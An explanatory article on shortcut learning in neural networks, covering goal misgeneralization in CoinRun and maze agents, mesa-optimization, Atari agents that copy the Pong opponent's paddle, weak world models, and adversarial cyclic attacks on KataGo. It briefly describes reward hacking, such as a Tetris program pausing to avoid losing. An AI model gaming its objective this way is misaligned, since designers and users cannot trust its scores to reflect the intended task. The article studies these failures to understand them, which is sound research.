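# When training rewards general competence but finds narrow solutions

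## What counts as a narrow solution to a general task?

Machine-learning systems often learn a rule that earns a high score in training but stops working when an incidental feature of the situation changes. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut, or narrow solution. A general solution keeps working across all the variations that a competent person would regard as the same task. Shortcuts have turned up in agents that play Atari games such as Pong, in Go programs, in image classifiers and in language models, often where a general skill would have satisfied the training objective just as well.

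All of these systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as the word "cow". A model is a network with particular values for its parameters. Designers set these values through training rather than by hand. They choose an objective, a formula that scores the model's outputs, and assemble training data. The training distribution is the range of inputs or situations that occur in training and how often each kind occurs.

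Training then adjusts the parameters, usually by gradient descent. For each parameter, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error on the current examples. It then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. This procedure only finds small changes that improve the current network, without ever comparing two complete strategies and picking the better one.

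In reinforcement learning, the model is an agent that acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a number called the reward after each step. Training adjusts the agent's policy so that the agent collects more reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions.

To check what a model has learned, developers usually split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. Researchers call this an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test because both parts come from the same distribution. An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test uses inputs that differ systematically from the training data, such as X-rays from another hospital or game levels with a new layout.

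### Stars, moons and the space of possible rules

Much of the later work on shortcuts starts from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed this pattern, but its performance dropped to random guessing when the researchers broke the pattern, because it had learned where the object was and nothing useful about what it looked like.

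The training pictures could not have corrected this. In *Shortcuts*, a version for general readers published in The Gradient, three of the same researchers point out that location and shape were both valid solutions under the training set-up. There was therefore no reason to expect the network to prefer shape, though people do expect it because they sort objects by shape themselves.

Geirhos and colleagues place this result in a series of nested sets. The outermost set holds every possible rule for turning pictures into labels. Most of these are useless. For example, "answer 'star' if there is a white pixel" calls every picture a star. The next set holds the rules that label the training pictures correctly. Some of these rules overfit, labelling only those pictures correctly, as a memorised list would. The third set holds the rules that also succeed on an i.i.d. test. The toy problem has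 at least three such rules, which use shape, location or the amount of white (moons are smaller than stars). The innermost set holds the intended solution, which still works when the objects move or change size. A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails outside the training distribution.

An ordinary held-out test therefore detects memorisation but not shortcuts. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them will pass any test that uses photographs from similar pastures. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that worked on scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its prediction on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

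The definition depends on human judgment, because someone has to say which rule was intended. Geirhos and colleagues concede that this is "in the eye of the beholder". A designer who wanted to sort pictures by position would call the location rule general and the shape rule a shortcut. Researchers have tried to define shortcuts without that judgment, but Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the field still lacks a unified formal definition. They find three in use: a shortcut is a feature that fails under distribution shift, one whose link to the label is not causal, or one that tiny adversarial changes can disrupt.

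Their own proposal compares two features at a time, using pairs of inputs that match in one feature and differ in the other. The feature that the model's errors follow is the shortcut relative to the other. This definition is precise but broad. One of their theorems shows that if some feature tracks the correct label perfectly, any model with accuracy above zero but below perfect has a shortcut relative to that feature. Because the definition covers all these imperfect models, it is better suited to measuring degrees of reliance than to sorting narrow solutions from general ones. The behavioural definition remains the practical one for comparing a game-playing agent with an image classifier, because it needs only a changed test and agreement about which changes leave the task the same.

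### Better by which measure?

Gradient descent optimizes only the score on the training distribution, where a general solution may do better than a shortcut, equally well, or worse. People who find a shortcut often overlook this when they ask why training didn't produce the general solution, which they assume was better.

In a simple platform game with 1,000 training levels, the character starts on the left and each level contains one coin, worth one point. The coin is at the right-hand end in 990 levels and off the direct path in the other ten. An agent that follows the rule "go right" scores 990, and one that follows the rule "fetch the coin" scores 1,000. If training ends with "go right", it has missed a solution that scores higher on its own objective. If the ten levels with the coin off the path are removed, both rules score 990 out of 990, so the objective ranks them equally. In a third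 version, all 1,000 levels remain, but the programmer wants a quick way to detect success and gives the point for reaching the right-hand end. If a level also stops once the agent has the coin, "go right" scores higher than "fetch the coin".

| Training set-up | "Go right" | "Fetch the coin" | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 levels, point for the coin | 990 | 1,000 | Missed |
| Only the 990 regular levels, point for the coin | 990 | 990 | Tied |
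| 1,000 levels, point for reaching the end | 1,000 | 990 | Mis-scored |

The stars and moons are a tied case, and so is the experiment behind the coin example. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game whose only reward is a coin at the far right of every level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but they ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agents' skills carry over to the new situation but their apparent goal turns out to be the wrong one.

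D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found ties in working systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. They retrained each model with arbitrary details changed, such as the random seed that sets the starting parameters. The copies did equally well on i.i.d. tests but diverged on stress tests. Such divergence is good evidence of a tie. Agreement between copies is weaker evidence that there is no tie, since the CoinRun agents behaved alike across seeds although the two rules tied exactly. Which of the tied solutions a system learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to one solution over others that fit the data equally well.

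Missed cases are more puzzling because the objective did favor the general solution. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games to study them. In one, a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese that is usually in the top left corner. The researchers varied the share of training levels in which the cheese was elsewhere. With ordinary training, the agents kept heading for the corner until about 10% of levels contradicted that rule. The figure was similar in the second game and about 1% in the third. Langosco and colleagues had already found that randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of CoinRun levels greatly reduced the problem, so there is evidently no universal threshold.

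A theorem from Abdel Sadek and colleagues explains why rare exceptions can have so little effect. If each level's score is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the narrow rule fails in a share α of levels, then following the rule everywhere lowers the average score by at most α. Real training stops short of the optimum, within a margin ε. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that follows the narrow rule everywhere is within that margin, and training may end there. In the coin example α is 0.01, so training can get within 1% of the best score with a policy that ignores the coin. The theorem establishes only that this outcome is possible. It doesn't model inductive bias and can't be used to predict how often training will end this way.

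The network in the cheese maze could have learned the general rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained the same kind of network with a procedure that favours levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best attainable score. These agents learned to go for the cheese when only 1% of the underlying levels contradicted the corner rule. Modest variety can also be enough under ordinary training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later coped with coins anywhere. In a maze, however, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept using location as a guide until the region that could hold the cheese was quite large.

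Training can also miss a solution for reasons other than rarity. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, observe that gradient descent is a local search, so it may never reach an excellent algorithm if all the algorithms near it perform poorly. For example, a complicated method may be useless when only half of it is in place, in which case no series of small improvements leads to the full method.

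Cases where the reward favours unwanted behaviour are called reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Sometimes the scoring rule is at fault and sometimes the environment has a loophole, though the boundary between the two is fuzzy. Geirhos and colleagues cite a program that was supposed to learn Tetris and instead learned to pause the game to avoid losing. More training will not help here, because the unwanted behaviour scores highest under the objective. The program also keeps scoring well by the rule its designers wrote, whereas a CoinRun agent's reward collapses as soon as the coin moves.

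Flawed data can have the same effect as a flawed reward. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the image did not show, in which case the highest-scoring model on those data would have to use the ink. This case most resembles the mis-scored ones.

Finding a real system's shortcut doesn't establish which of these cases it belongs to. To show that training missed a better solution, one has to show that such a solution was available under the same objective, which in practice means producing it with another training run or writing it by hand. For large models, that comparison is often lacking.

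### Inner optimizers

So far this section has described how a model behaves, but we can also ask what kind of computation produces the behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through parameter values, and when it trains a network it is called the base optimizer. If the trained network also searches, using its own internal objective, it is an inner optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer. The term refers to the network's algorithm, not to a second agent hidden within the network.

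A system can produce good results without being an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no search; the person who designed it did. Similarly, an agent that always reaches the right-hand end of a level might be comparing routes by how far right they lead, or it might be following reflexes to press "right" and jump at obstacles. Langosco and colleagues therefore state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists.

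"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that varied environments should favour inner optimizers, because search is a general method that can adapt to each new situation. But when a simple rule scores almost perfectly, the objective exerts little pressure towards anything as elaborate as search. The cases the rule gets wrong also show that training can fail to reach a higher-scoring solution even when one exists.

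### How to tell that a solution is narrow

The most direct evidence of a narrow solution comes from changing the environment while keeping the task the same. This can also reveal which narrow rule the model follows. The CoinRun agents might have learned to move right, or to move towards the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, and the agents went through it in all 114 trials in which they reached it, which favours "move right". Another test puts two cues in conflict. The same researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem, which shows that it relied on colour over shape. Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer wanted, so the test can count against the model only if there is an agreed right answer.

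An agent can also fail under changed conditions because it is incompetent, as when it gets stuck. Passing rules out only the shortcuts that the change would have exposed. For example, randomising the size of the stars and moons exposes a rule that counts white pixels, but not the location rule.

Adversarial tests search for inputs on which the model fails, so they can find weaknesses that random variation would almost never hit. They show that a failure exists, but this is little evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use. Geirhos and colleagues treat a successful attack that leaves an input's meaning intact as a sign that something like shortcut learning may be occurring.

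Researchers can also look inside the network. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activations to test whether they encode a given fact, such as the coin's position. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Researchers can get stronger evidence by altering the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes. Sometimes a component's own output is informative. The CoinRun agents contained a "critic", a part that estimates future reward, and Langosco and colleagues found that its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, with or without a coin in view. The estimates were highest next to the wall, but the part that chose the actions kept moving the agent through it, so even a small agent may not have a single goal.

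Behavioural tests can show that a solution is narrow, but showing that a network searches internally requires inspecting it, since a rich enough stock of reflexes could produce the same moves. In the meantime, Geirhos and colleagues suggest that, by default, we should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain its performance, a rule they adapt from a maxim in animal psychology. They add that they are not claiming networks cannot acquire such abilities.

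## How did Atari agents score highly without learning the game?

Atari games became the standard test for reinforcement learning in the 2010s. The Arcade Learning Environment, a research package, runs dozens of old console games and gives an agent the same screen image, joystick controls and score that a human player would have. In 2015 the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, learned to play many of these games from pixels alone, using the same network design for each. Later agents beat human scores in every game of the usual set, and many people took this as a sign that the agents had learned the games.

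The Atari games originally ran without any randomness, so the same joystick movements from the start always led to the same result. A program could score well by finding one good sequence of actions and repeating it, without using any information from the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) tested such a program, called the Brute. In the game Asterix, it averaged 6,909 points, about twice DQN's 3,501. The paper then introduced "sticky actions", which give the game a 25% chance at each step of ignoring the new command and repeating the previous one. The Brute's average fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. Sticky actions have since become common practice in Atari research.

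DQN's score evidently did not depend on a perfectly repeatable game, but an agent that responds to the screen may still be responding to the wrong thing on it. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. *Schema Networks* (2017) trained an agent with A3C, then a leading method, on the normal game and afterwards raised the paddle by a few pixels. The change disrupted its play, which the paper attributes to the agent not having learned how actions move the paddle and how the paddle moves the ball. The agent had trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what later studies used, so some of the weakness may reflect short training. The test also doesn't show which rule the agent had learned instead, but researchers were able to identify the rule an agent had learned in Pong.

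### Following the opponent's paddle

In Pong, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left, and each tries to hit the ball past the other. The first to reach 21 points wins, so the margin runs from −21 to 21. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that agents can win comfortably while making little use of the ball's position.

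The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle stays at almost the same height as the ball, with a slight delay. The researchers let a random player run for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 99.6%. The opponent's paddle keeps tracking the ball's height after returning it, so an agent that keeps its own paddle level with the opponent's will be in about the right place when the ball arrives. The opponent's paddle may even be easier to locate than the ball, because the ball flickers.

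Delfosse and colleagues noticed this because they had built agents whose decisions a person can follow. Such an agent lists the objects on the screen and their positions, calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, and then chooses an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those quantities. The researchers found that the questions behind a move in Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and included very little about the ball.

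Ordinary deep networks have no such list of questions, so researchers often examine them with saliency maps, also called importance maps, which mark the parts of the picture that most affect the network's output. For Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that tracks the ball and aims past its opponent. But these maps show only where the relevant pixels are, not how the network uses them. The opponent's paddle could be highlighted equally well because the agent avoids it or because the agent copies it.

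Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain reinforcement-learning agents and concluded that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify. They recommended using the maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing them by changing the game.

Delfosse and colleagues made two such changes. In the first, the opponent played as usual but was invisible, and agents trained on normal Pong dropped to the level of random play. The unfamiliar image alone could have caused this drop, because the agents had never seen a screen with a missing paddle in training. The second change avoided this problem by keeping the opponent visible but making it stand still from the moment it returned the ball until the agent hit it back. Every object looked normal, and only the link between the opponent's height and the ball's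 was broken.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) built this version in *HackAtari*. They had no source code for the games, so they found the cell in the console's memory that controls the opponent's position and overwrote it whenever the ball was heading for the agent. They trained agents on normal Pong with PPO, a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly. These agents won by an average of 16.0 points in the normal game and lost by 12.6 against the frozen opponent. Random play loses by about 20, so the agents kept some ability to return the ball. Copying a motionless paddle presumably still works when the ball comes back level, and the agents may also have used the ball itself to some extent.

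### Easier games, lower scores

To find out whether Pong was an exception, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested a range of agents on altered versions of 17 games. They mostly chose changes that make a game easier for people or leave its difficulty the same, so that added difficulty couldn't explain why an agent did badly on those versions.

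Some of the changes were cosmetic, such as a new colour for the player in Boxing. Others removed a challenge. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars stood still. In Frostbite, where the player hops between ice floes, the floes were lined up and no longer drifted. In Kangaroo, the researchers removed the monkeys and coconuts that could kill the mother kangaroo as she climbs to rescue her joey.

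The agents included DQN and three of its descendants (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, a method that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. The researchers also tested several "object-centric" agents, which receive a simplified picture or a list of objects instead of raw pixels. All the agents had trained on the original games with sticky actions, most of them for 200 million frames. None received further training before the test. Each agent type played 30 episodes of every version.

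To check that the altered games were easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded the scores, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. The study covered 15 games with one change each. The researchers give the number of participants as both 128 and 134. The results are probably based on 128 people, since according to an appendix, 160 completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions.

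People improved on 13 of the 15 games, usually by a wide margin. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. The agents mostly did worse. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel-based agents did even worse. When the cars in Freeway were stopped, DQN went from 27 crossings to none and PPO from 31 to about 8, while people went from 18 to 36. When the player in Boxing turned red, every pixel-based agent went from winning heavily to roughly breaking even or losing.

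The results for Pong show how differently the agents responded to the same change:

| Player | Normal Pong | Frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO with object masks | 18 | 12 |
| Human participants | −15.2 | −12.2 |

Blüml and colleagues compared players by relative change, (*B* − *A*)/*A*, where *A* is a player's margin over random play in the original game and *B* is the same margin in the altered one. Random play in Pong scores about −20.6, which gives DQN a margin of 39.6 in the original game and 5.6 in the altered one, a fall of 86%. People's margin rose 55%, from 5.4 to 8.4. But the participants were beginners who lost heavily in both versions, and they did only slightly better than DQN against the frozen opponent. The comparison is good evidence that people kept what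 skill they had and DQN did not, but it doesn't show that people are much better at the altered game.

Several features of the study also favoured the human players. They always played the altered version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and the example instruction page for Freeway told them that all the cars had stopped. In Asterix, the change raised even the random player's score almost tenfold, which suggests that the same play earned more points. These problems, along with groups as small as eight people, make the size of the human gains uncertain, but they do little to explain why an agent that can cross a road through moving traffic fails when the cars are stopped.

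IMPALA held up better than most agents, staying above the expert human benchmark on average across the altered games, and its Pong score hardly changed. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its way of collecting data and its smoother policy updates may be responsible, but they didn't test this by removing one feature at a time. IMPALA's larger network is another possible explanation, but an appendix describes the PPO agents, which did badly, as having the same style of network.

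Object-centric agents coped well with changes of colour, as one would expect from inputs that leave out most information about appearance. In Boxing with a red player, PPO with object masks (pictures that keep the objects and blank out the background) fell from 94 to 80, while PPO on raw pixels fell from 99 to −1. The agents with readable decision trees lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to gameplay still caused large drops, so giving an agent the objects' positions does not prevent it from learning a narrow rule about them. When the ice floes in Frostbite stood still, no object-centric agent averaged more than 70 points, while people's scores rose from about 1,400 to 7,500.

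These tests are becoming more common. *JAXtari* (2026), a newer suite of modifiable Atari games, includes the frozen Pong opponent, and *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on 13 original games before testing them on HackAtari's variations. Blüml and colleagues warn that as the tests become popular, developers may fit their agents to these particular changes.

### Did the agents have any reason to prepare?

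It is fair to object that a Pong agent that never met a motionless opponent in training had no reason to prepare for one. This is correct as far as the objective goes, because copying the opponent and tracking the ball required nearly the same movements throughout training and earned nearly the same points.

The best evidence for this comes from agents whose decisions people can read. Delfosse and colleagues trained some of them without the opponent in the list of objects, and without other details they judged irrelevant, so the agents had to rely on the ball. These agents won normal Pong by 17.5 points on average. Agents that could use the opponent's position won by 17.2, and the difference is well within the variation between runs. Pong is therefore a tied case, though the tie may not be exact for agents that work from pixels, since a flickering ball is harder to detect than a paddle. Still,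 nothing suggests that training failed to find a strategy with a clearly higher score.

The network was also capable of learning a better strategy. In the *HackAtari* experiments, Delfosse and colleagues trained other PPO agents directly against the frozen opponent, and these won by 18.1 points. The result was similar in Ms. Pac-Man. Agents trained on the original maze scored 2,312 there but 456 in a new one, while agents trained in the new maze scored 2,228 in it. The researchers infer that the agents had memorized a route rather than learned to navigate.

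The objection that the agents never trained against a frozen opponent explains why they learned what they did, but it doesn't support the claim that they had learned the game. The ball was on the screen throughout training, and freezing the opponent doesn't change how to return it. People hadn't practised against a frozen opponent either, but they had years of experience with moving objects, while the agents began with random parameters. The human comparison is therefore evidence of how differently the two play after training, but much weaker evidence of which learns better from the same experience.

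Other Atari failures belong to different categories. Kangaroo is a mis-scored case, because an agent that stays on the bottom floor punching monkeys earns more in total than one that climbs up to the joey. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey, their agents completed the level.

Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents from the start on a version of Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts. The agents scored nothing, while a small group of people averaged 12,200 points. A change in the game after training can't explain this failure, because there was no such change. The only rewards left were further up the level, and the agents never found them, so they had nothing to learn from. The same thing happened in Donkey Kong without barrels.

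### Strong agents with weak world models

Another way to meet the objection is to leave the game unchanged and examine what the agent has learned about it. This is possible with some Atari agents because they contain a world model, a separate component that predicts the next observation from past observations and actions. Such an agent repeatedly plays the real game for a while, trains its world model on the recordings, and then practises its policy inside the world model as if it were the game. Testing the world model's predictions can show whether an agent that plays well also simulates the game well.

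In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation on five agents: DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM. They first reproduced each agent's training and obtained Pong scores comparable to the published ones. They then froze the trained world models and examined them in two ways.

First, they connected each world model to an outside policy trained on real Pong and inspected the frame sequences the model generated. Balls vanished or reversed direction in mid-flight, paddles disappeared, and STORM's paddle didn't respond properly to commands. The sequences had looked consistent when the agents' own policies were in control. The errors appeared when the outside policy took the simulation into situations that those policies tended not to produce.

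Second, the researchers trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen world model, using the agent's own learning method, and tested it in the real game. If the world model had been an accurate copy of Pong, the new policy should have done about as well as the original.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen world model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
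| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

All five new policies lost at Pong, and STORM's didn't win a point. DreamerV3 was already a weak player, but the other four had been beating the computer by wide margins. On Atari100K, a set of 26 games in which agents get only 100,000 steps of real play, the new policies also scored below the originals in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. The researchers left DIAMOND out because each game would have taken more than two weeks of computing. They trained each agent only once, so individual scores could change with another run, but the direction is consistent across four designs and many games.

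Lu and colleagues suggest that during normal training, the world model needs to be accurate only near situations the current policy reaches, and only for a short time, because new recordings of the real game keep correcting it. It works as a "local data augmentor", producing extra practice material close to what the agent has just experienced. A new policy trained in a frozen model gets no such corrections, so it can learn tactics that succeed only because of the model's errors.

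To test this, the researchers froze the world models partway through training and let the policies keep learning. If constant correction mattered, the policies should have gotten worse. Those of DreamerV3 and DIAMOND did, and TWISTER showed a weaker effect. Simulus did not get worse, and STORM's results showed no consistent pattern. The explanation therefore accounts for only part of the gap.

A further experiment suggests that losing track of the ball was part of the problem. The Pong ball covers very few pixels, so a model that loses track of it still predicts nearly all of the picture correctly. Lu and colleagues trained new world models on a fixed set of recordings and gave errors around the ball extra weight. Policies trained inside these models improved by 6 to 12 points for every design except STORM, whose main fault was poor response to commands. Even the best policy lost by an average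 of one point. It seems that predicting the ball better would have lowered the world model's training error all along, but by too little to have much influence on what it learned.

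## Why do Go programs stronger than any human lose to a simple trick?

An Atari agent plays against a fixed game, so it can settle on a flawed rule that is never penalized. A program that learns Go by playing against itself faces an opponent that improves whenever it does. Once the opponent learns to exploit a weakness, the program should start losing games, and training should then remove the weakness. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) states this expectation for Go and chess, where extensive self-play should explore the game well enough to reach a superhuman level, given enough computing power and a large enough network. Self-play did produce superhuman Go programs, but they kept a weakness that a person can learn to exploit.

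In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and takes it off the board. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

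KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, is a leading open-source Go program. Its neural network takes a board position and produces two main outputs: a policy, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to explore possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the policy favours or that have led to high values. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions explored before each move. Programmers wrote this search by hand, unlike the look-ahead that researchers have found inside some chess networks.

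During training, KataGo plays both sides of a game. The policy learns to predict the moves that the search chose, and the value learns to predict who won. Search usually improves on the raw policy, so each round of training makes the policy stronger and gives the next search a better starting point. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but their experiments showed that KataGo was far from that ideal.

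### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained an attacker program to beat KataGo, and a Go expert on their team annotated one of the attacker's typical wins. KataGo played black with 1,600 visits per move. The attacker opened with weak moves, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. At move 20 the attacker began building a small square group that looked dead, meaning it seemed unable to escape capture. KataGo's stones gradually surrounded it.

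By move 74, KataGo was forming a ring of stones that looped around the attacker's small group and connected back to itself. Researchers call such a ring a cyclic group, and the method the cyclic attack. From that move on, the attacker slowly surrounded the ring. Until the attacker's move 189, KataGo could have saved it with a simple move and won by a huge margin. The expert thought that even someone who had played for a few months might have found that move. KataGo played elsewhere, and after move 189 nothing could save the ring.

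In games like this one, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until very late. The estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

### How the attacker learned it

The attacker trained much as KataGo had, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers needed to run KataGo's network but not to see its parameters. The attacker started with random parameters and would have lost almost every game to the full-strength program, so the researchers first trained it against an early version of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

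The first attacker instead induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but failed once KataGo used 32 visits. KataGo had trained under the scoring rules used in these games, and the researchers had switched off the features that imitate the human custom of agreeing on which stones are dead before counting. This counts against some people's suspicion that KataGo was following that custom. The researchers then blocked early passing with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, which learned to exploit rings.

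This second attacker used 600 visits per move. Its results against KataGo's strongest network at the time, without the rule against early passing, were:

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits per move. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

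The attacker ranked at about the level of a novice in more than 2,300 games against the public on an online server over a month. Ordinary amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so its success must come from a specific weakness in KataGo.

More search helps, up to a point. In ten positions where KataGo had made its last losing mistake at 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000 visits. But when attackers trained against more search, they set traps that took longer to close. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion. The search relies on the network's value estimates, so it presumably does little to reveal the danger if the network rates the ring as safe in most of the positions explored.

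Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, then studied the attacker's games and used the method without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the same server, a version of KataGo unconnected to the team. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage, and beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other people have since repeated the attack against several programs, so it does not depend on an exact sequence of moves.

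### What KataGo gets wrong

To test whether the ring itself was responsible, Wang and colleagues compared three pairs of positions. Within each pair, they moved one stone or changed the colour of one or two stones, so that the ring was complete in one position and broken in the other. The score, the best next move and the real safety of every group were almost the same in both. Yet in two of the pairs, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

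The researchers also compared activations inside the network. In layer 26, two or three channels (maps with one number for each point on the board) differed across the entire board, and earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the original network with a later one that had trained on cyclic positions. A similar small change had no such effect when the ring was already broken elsewhere.

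This evidence links the channels to rings but doesn't show that the channels cause the misjudgement. The original and retrained networks begin to diverge sharply around layer 21, so the difference in layer 26 may result from something earlier. A stronger test would be to alter these activations and see whether KataGo's evaluation changed.

Wu has suggested that the network may count a group's liberties by passing information along the group from stone to stone. In a ring, the information can travel all the way round to where it started, and the network may not detect that it has already counted those liberties. It would then count the same few liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. This fits KataGo's misplaced confidence, but it remains a conjecture because nobody has traced such a counting process in the network.

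### Attempts to fix it

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-picked positions with cyclic groups, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a percent. Within six months the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the newer networks, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and also tested two other defences. The table shows how cyclic attackers performed against each defended network after training against it. The figures for computing power include the attacker's earlier training.

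| Defended network | KataGo-style search per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing power, relative to the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | 65,536 visits | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | 4,096 visits | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% | 9% |
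| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 visits | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% | 467% |

Between December 2023 and May 2024, Wu added positions from the newest attackers to KataGo's training. The May network still lost more often than the December one, but the two faced different attackers, so the results don't show that the defence got weaker.

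For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, the final network reliably beat all the earlier attackers when it used a moderate amount of search, but it lost to new ones. One new attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made attacks harder. All the attackers in this experiment used some form of the ring. The variations are subtle to a person and no harder to defend against, but the network seemed to have to learn them more or less one at a time.

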